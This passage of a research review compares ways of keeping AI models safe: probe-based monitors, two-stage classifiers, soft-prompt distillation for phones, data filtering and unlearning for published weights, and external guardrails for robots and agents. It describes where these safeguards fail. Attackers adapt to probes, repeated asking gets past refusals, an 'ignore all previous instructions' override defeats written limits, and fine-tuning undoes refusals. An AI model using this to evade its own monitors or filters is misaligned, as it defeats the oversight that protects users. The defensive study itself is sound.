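The monitor then uses the highest value the running score reaches. If 10 consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.01, but the running score peaks at 0.999. A third kind of probe adds a question about whether the prompt is harmful and reads the activations at the end of that question.

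A larger option is to copy the model's last layer and train the copy to output "harmful" or "not". The original layer still generates the answers.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained all the monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included some transformed in unfamiliar ways and about 2,500 that red-teamers had used to get harmful answers. The table compares the monitors with separate classifiers of four sizes, which added 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% to the compute. The compute figures for the first, second and fourth monitors are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's design secret.

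| Monitor | Extra compute | Accuracy on the test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over the prompt | 0.1% | Below the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe, running score | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe with an added question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About the same as the 25% classifier |

Retraining up to 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one. The partly retrained monitors also fitted familiar data worse than separate classifiers that did equally well on the test. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the large model underneath helps the monitors generalize to unfamiliar prompts.

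A two-stage check lowers the cost of using a strong classifier. If f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on, then

total cost = cost of first stage + f · cost of second stage

Suppose a probe adds 0.1% to the main model's compute and sends 4% of harmless prompts to a classifier as large as the main model. Together they add 4.1%, compared with 100% for running the large classifier on every prompt. In the experiments, two-stage checks cut this extra compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Some were slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone, probably because the two stages made different mistakes on harmless prompts and the system blocked a prompt only if both flagged it.

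However, nobody had attacked these monitors directly. The red-teamers had written their prompts against other Claude models, without knowing about the monitors. Anthropic later extensively red-teamed a probe-based system, which it estimates adds about 1% to compute.

Google has also put probes into use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The two-stage system relies on the probe when its score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a language model. One version made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers redesigned them to pick out the most suspicious tokens instead of averaging across tokens. The new designs did little to reduce the success of attackers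 who adapted to them.

Probes are small enough that a developer can use a separate one for each kind of harm. *GateWatch* (2026) describes a stress test with 1,000 probes running alongside one model.

Saving compute is therefore no longer a strong reason to remove the filter from a hosted model. Keeping it lets the developer change the policy quickly and see who is attacking the system. Refusal training is still useful as another layer, especially if it teaches the model to refuse requests that the filter misses.

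### Phones

A second model may not fit on a phone. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026), from the chip company Qualcomm, found that adding a filter to a model with 1 billion parameters doubled the memory it needed and raised the computation for each token from 2.1 billion operations to 4.6 billion. The user also waits longer for the first word, because this filter judges only complete answers.

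The researchers distilled the model and its filter together into a "soft prompt", 100 learned vectors placed before the user's message. The soft prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds less than 1% to memory and less than 10% to compute. This experiment is closer to the title question than the refusal experiments described earlier, because the teacher was the model with its filter and the researchers tested teacher and student on the same unfamiliar prompts.

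They measured the difference between the two with total variation distance. For the filtered system p and the student q, it is

TV(p, q) = ½ · Σ_r | p(r | x) − q(r | x) |

where r runs over all possible responses to the prompt x. If the distance is 0.05, the two systems' chances of giving an unsafe answer to x differ by at most 5 percentage points. But training reduces the distance only on the training prompts, so this is no guarantee for new ones.

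In practice, they trained with a related loss that was easier to optimize. Let u be the filter's probability that a draft y is unsafe. Averaged over drafts, training maximizes

(1 − u) · min( 0, log( q(y | x) / (1 − u) ) ) + u · min( 0, log( q(refusal | x) / u ) )

The second term stops rewarding further increases in the student's probability of refusal once it reaches u. If every draft for a prompt scores 0.9, a student that refuses 90% of the time gets the full reward from this term, so a user can still get past its refusals by asking repeatedly.

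The main test was HarmBench, whose adversarial prompts did not resemble the training data. The filter raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama's share of safe answers from 71% to 99%. Distillation improved safety by about 20% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter Llama. It helped less on a separate set of jailbreaks, but still improved safety by over 5% for both Llama models tested.

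Using the filter's score directly as a reward gave little improvement on HarmBench. Soft prompts did better than LoRA with the same number of trainable values, by more than 20% in some cases. On a phone, the distilled Llama model's instruction-following score fell from 68.9% to 65.4%, and its school mathematics score fell from 52.5% to 48.5%.

These results probably overstate the students' safety, because versions of Llama Guard 3 served as both filter and judge. The reported tests also used fixed prompts, so they don't measure how well the students would resist an attacker who targets them.

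A soft prompt might also lose its effect if later text overrides it. In *DUET* (2026), researchers gave a model written instructions not to answer questions about Harry Potter. Telling it to ignore all previous instructions raised its score on those questions from 4.5 to 37.6. When they distilled the same refusals into the weights, the score rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. Soft prompts may be harder to override than written instructions, but a developer should test them against instructions like this and in long conversations.

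Built-in safety makes sense on a phone when the alternative is no protection. A probe could be a useful addition because it needs no second language model. The manufacturer can send a new soft prompt in a software update, but has to train and test it first, and phones that don't update keep the old policy. If a request could lead to serious harm, the phone could send it to a hosted model with a full filter, provided the phone is online and sending the request wouldn't violate the user's privacy.

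### Published weights

A filter is a separate program, so anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave it out. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out that a filter also can't stop anyone from changing the weights. The developer can't recall or update existing copies either. These limits matter more as downloadable models improve, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best of them only several months behind the best hosted models.

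Safety therefore has to be in the weights, but a few hundred steps of further training can undo a model's refusals, according to Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A stronger approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous knowledge.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this by removing documents related to biological weapons from the training data. This is a different kind of filtering, which leaves no filter running at deployment. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The strictest version dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Another version used a small classifier to restore some of the harmless documents.

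The resulting models showed much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and scored about as well as before on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models given safeguards after pretraining could withstand.

But the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations on harmful topics, helped. No combination of safeguards withstood further training when combined with information in the prompt.

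The protection against further training is also limited. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse it with less than $100 of computing. Getting the data may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that a set of fairly harmless stand-in data and tests cost over $200,000 to make. In a similar experiment on protein models, Maiwald and colleagues restored the largest model's lost performance with about $80 of computing.

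*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that removing information does not guarantee slow relearning, and reports conditions in which the filtered models' measured advantage disappeared. Data filtering can make misuse harder, but a developer can't rely on it to make a published model permanently safe.

### Unlearning followed by distillation

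Filtering the data means training a new model, while unlearning tries to remove an ability from a finished one, often by training the model to do badly at it. The ability usually returns quickly with further training. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) found that distilling the unlearned model into a new one makes the ability much harder to recover.

Their first experiment shows why unlearning alone is weak. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs, until the KL divergence between them was close to zero. When they later trained both on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, because its weights still contained much of its knowledge of Korean.

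A student with random starting weights also learned to match the English-only model. It then learned Korean about as slowly as its teacher did, because it had no hidden knowledge to recover.

Next, they used a bilingual model that had been trained to unlearn Korean as the teacher. Its student, which again started from random weights, kept the teacher's English and resisted relearning Korean much better than the teacher did. The same happened with arithmetic, where the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The student did worse when the teacher's unlearning had been less successful.

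Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so they also tried damaging the teacher's weights and repairing them by distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) · (unlearned weights) + α · β · (random noise)

A larger α erases more of the old model, and β sets the strength of the noise. More damage made relearning harder, but repair took more compute. At the strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data, used 60–80% of the compute, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

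Most of these experiments used models with about 100 million parameters. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model tested for dangerous knowledge, the method again slowed relearning, but the model's MMLU score fell by almost 5%. The researchers suspect they used too little text for the repair.

### Why refusals may not transfer as well

The success of this method doesn't show that distillation will preserve refusals. Here the student doesn't learn what the teacher unlearned because the teacher's outputs no longer contain it. To refuse like its teacher, a student has to learn which requests are harmful, including rare kinds, and refuse them even when it knows the answers.

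Distillation tends to lose whatever seldom appears in the training outputs. This is useful when it removes knowledge about weapons, but harmful when it removes a refusal that the teacher rarely gives. For example, Mansurov and colleagues' student models did not learn their teachers' rare refusals from ordinary text.

The starting weights differ too. Lee, Foote and colleagues got their best results by starting from random or heavily damaged weights. A developer distilling a filter would usually start from a finished chat model, which already has the knowledge that the refusals are meant to withhold. Like the bilingual model, the distilled model could match its teacher's outputs and still have the dangerous ability.

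O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that removing documents from the training data can keep a model from learning facts about a specialized subject, because those facts come from a small set of documents. They suggest that a willingness to help with harmful requests is harder to filter out, since it needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from ordinary text. They cite studies in which models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak, even after safety training. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far.

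A developer who publishes a model's weights should therefore remove dangerous knowledge from the model where the subject is narrow enough, and train it to refuse requests that could lead to other harms. If even a few successful misuses would be catastrophic, neither method is strong enough to justify publishing a model capable of enabling them.

### Robots and agents

Once a robot makes a mistake, it may be too late to correct it. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that robots that run on foundation models need safeguards outside the model. They distinguish physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, from the safety of decisions, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Their account of safety also requires that people near a robot can predict what it will do.

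One proposed design has a gate that checks the robot's plans and another that checks its movements. Neither gate should share weights or training objectives with the model, and the model should not be able to bypass either one. Both are needed because a collision filter can't detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous, and a language model that reviews plans may be too slow to prevent a collision.

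The opposing view is that safety belongs in the model. A model trained for safety from the start could learn to represent the world in terms of what is safe, and choose well in situations nobody wrote a rule for. Kim, Chen and colleagues agree that this kind of training improves typical behaviour, but they object that nothing stops the robot when the model fails in an unfamiliar situation. Such failures are also hard to train against, because real-world data contain few catastrophes.

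Outside safeguards can also cause harm. In one of their examples, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks into its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop while still holding the pan. They suggest that the monitor should instead widen the robot's safety margin, for example from 0.3 metres to 1 metre, so that the robot can slow down and put the pan somewhere else. Stopping may be unsafe for a robot, even though refusing is usually safe for a chatbot.

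The paper argues from examples and doesn't measure how much safer the gates would make a robot. It also acknowledges that gates built on large models may have the same blind spots as the robot's own model and may respond too slowly. The case for keeping an outside check is still strong. Every drone controller that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained with a filter broke its limits after they removed the filter. The humanoid robot that walked safely without its filter is a counterexample, but only for the situations its developers tested.

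The same reasoning applies to software agents that can send money or delete files. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes probes that flag a malicious request before an agent acts on it. For actions that can't be undone, a second check with different weaknesses, such as the fixed rules Yang tested, would be worth the delay. These checks should run where the agent can't alter them.

For robots and agents, built-in safety works best as an addition to the filter. Training can make the model propose fewer unsafe actions, so the filter interrupts it less often.

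### A test a developer could run

A developer can find out what distillation preserved by comparing the original and distilled models, each with and without the filter.

Before training anything, the developer sets aside some types of harm, languages and families of attack, which should not appear in the training data for the filter or the student. Kramár and colleagues did something similar with their probes. They kept long prompts, existing jailbreaks and automated attacks for the final test, and chose the thresholds on different data.

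The configurations then need the same false-positive rate, or one may look safer only because it refuses more. The student has no threshold to adjust, so the developer measures what share of harmless requests it refuses and adjusts the filter on the original model to match. If the student refuses 0.5% of harmless requests, the original model and its filter should together also refuse 0.5%.

Adding a filter to that student would push the rate above 0.5%. To keep the combined system at 0.5%, the developer needs a student trained to refuse less, perhaps 0.3%, so that the filter can add the other 0.2%. The harmless requests should include both ordinary traffic and requests that resemble harmful ones, with separate results for each. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 requests would produce about 10 refusals, too few to match the rates accurately, while 100,000 would produce about 100.

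The developer should also test each configuration with new attacks, giving every attacker the same time and number of attempts. A judge unrelated to the filter should grade the answers, and people should check a sample. The developer should repeat the distillation several times, since students of the same teacher can differ.

The results should show each held-out group separately, because an average dominated by familiar attacks would hide a weakness in a smaller group. Suppose the original model with its filter lets through 4% of familiar attacks and 10% of attacks in new languages, while the student without a filter lets through 5% and 25%. The student does almost as well on familiar attacks, but its failure rate rises by 20 percentage points in new languages, compared with 6 for the filtered model.

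Recording which prompts get past both the student and the filter is also useful. The joint-failure formula then gives the correlation between their mistakes, which shows how much protection the filter still adds.

If the distilled model with the filter does no better than the original with the filter, distillation has added no measurable protection while the filter is in place. If the distilled model alone matches the filtered original on every held-out group, the developer has some evidence for dropping the filter where it is expensive to run. The number of attacks tested limits how strong that evidence can be. Even if none of 300 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could be about 1%. That rate may be acceptable for rude language on a phone but not for weapon instructions.
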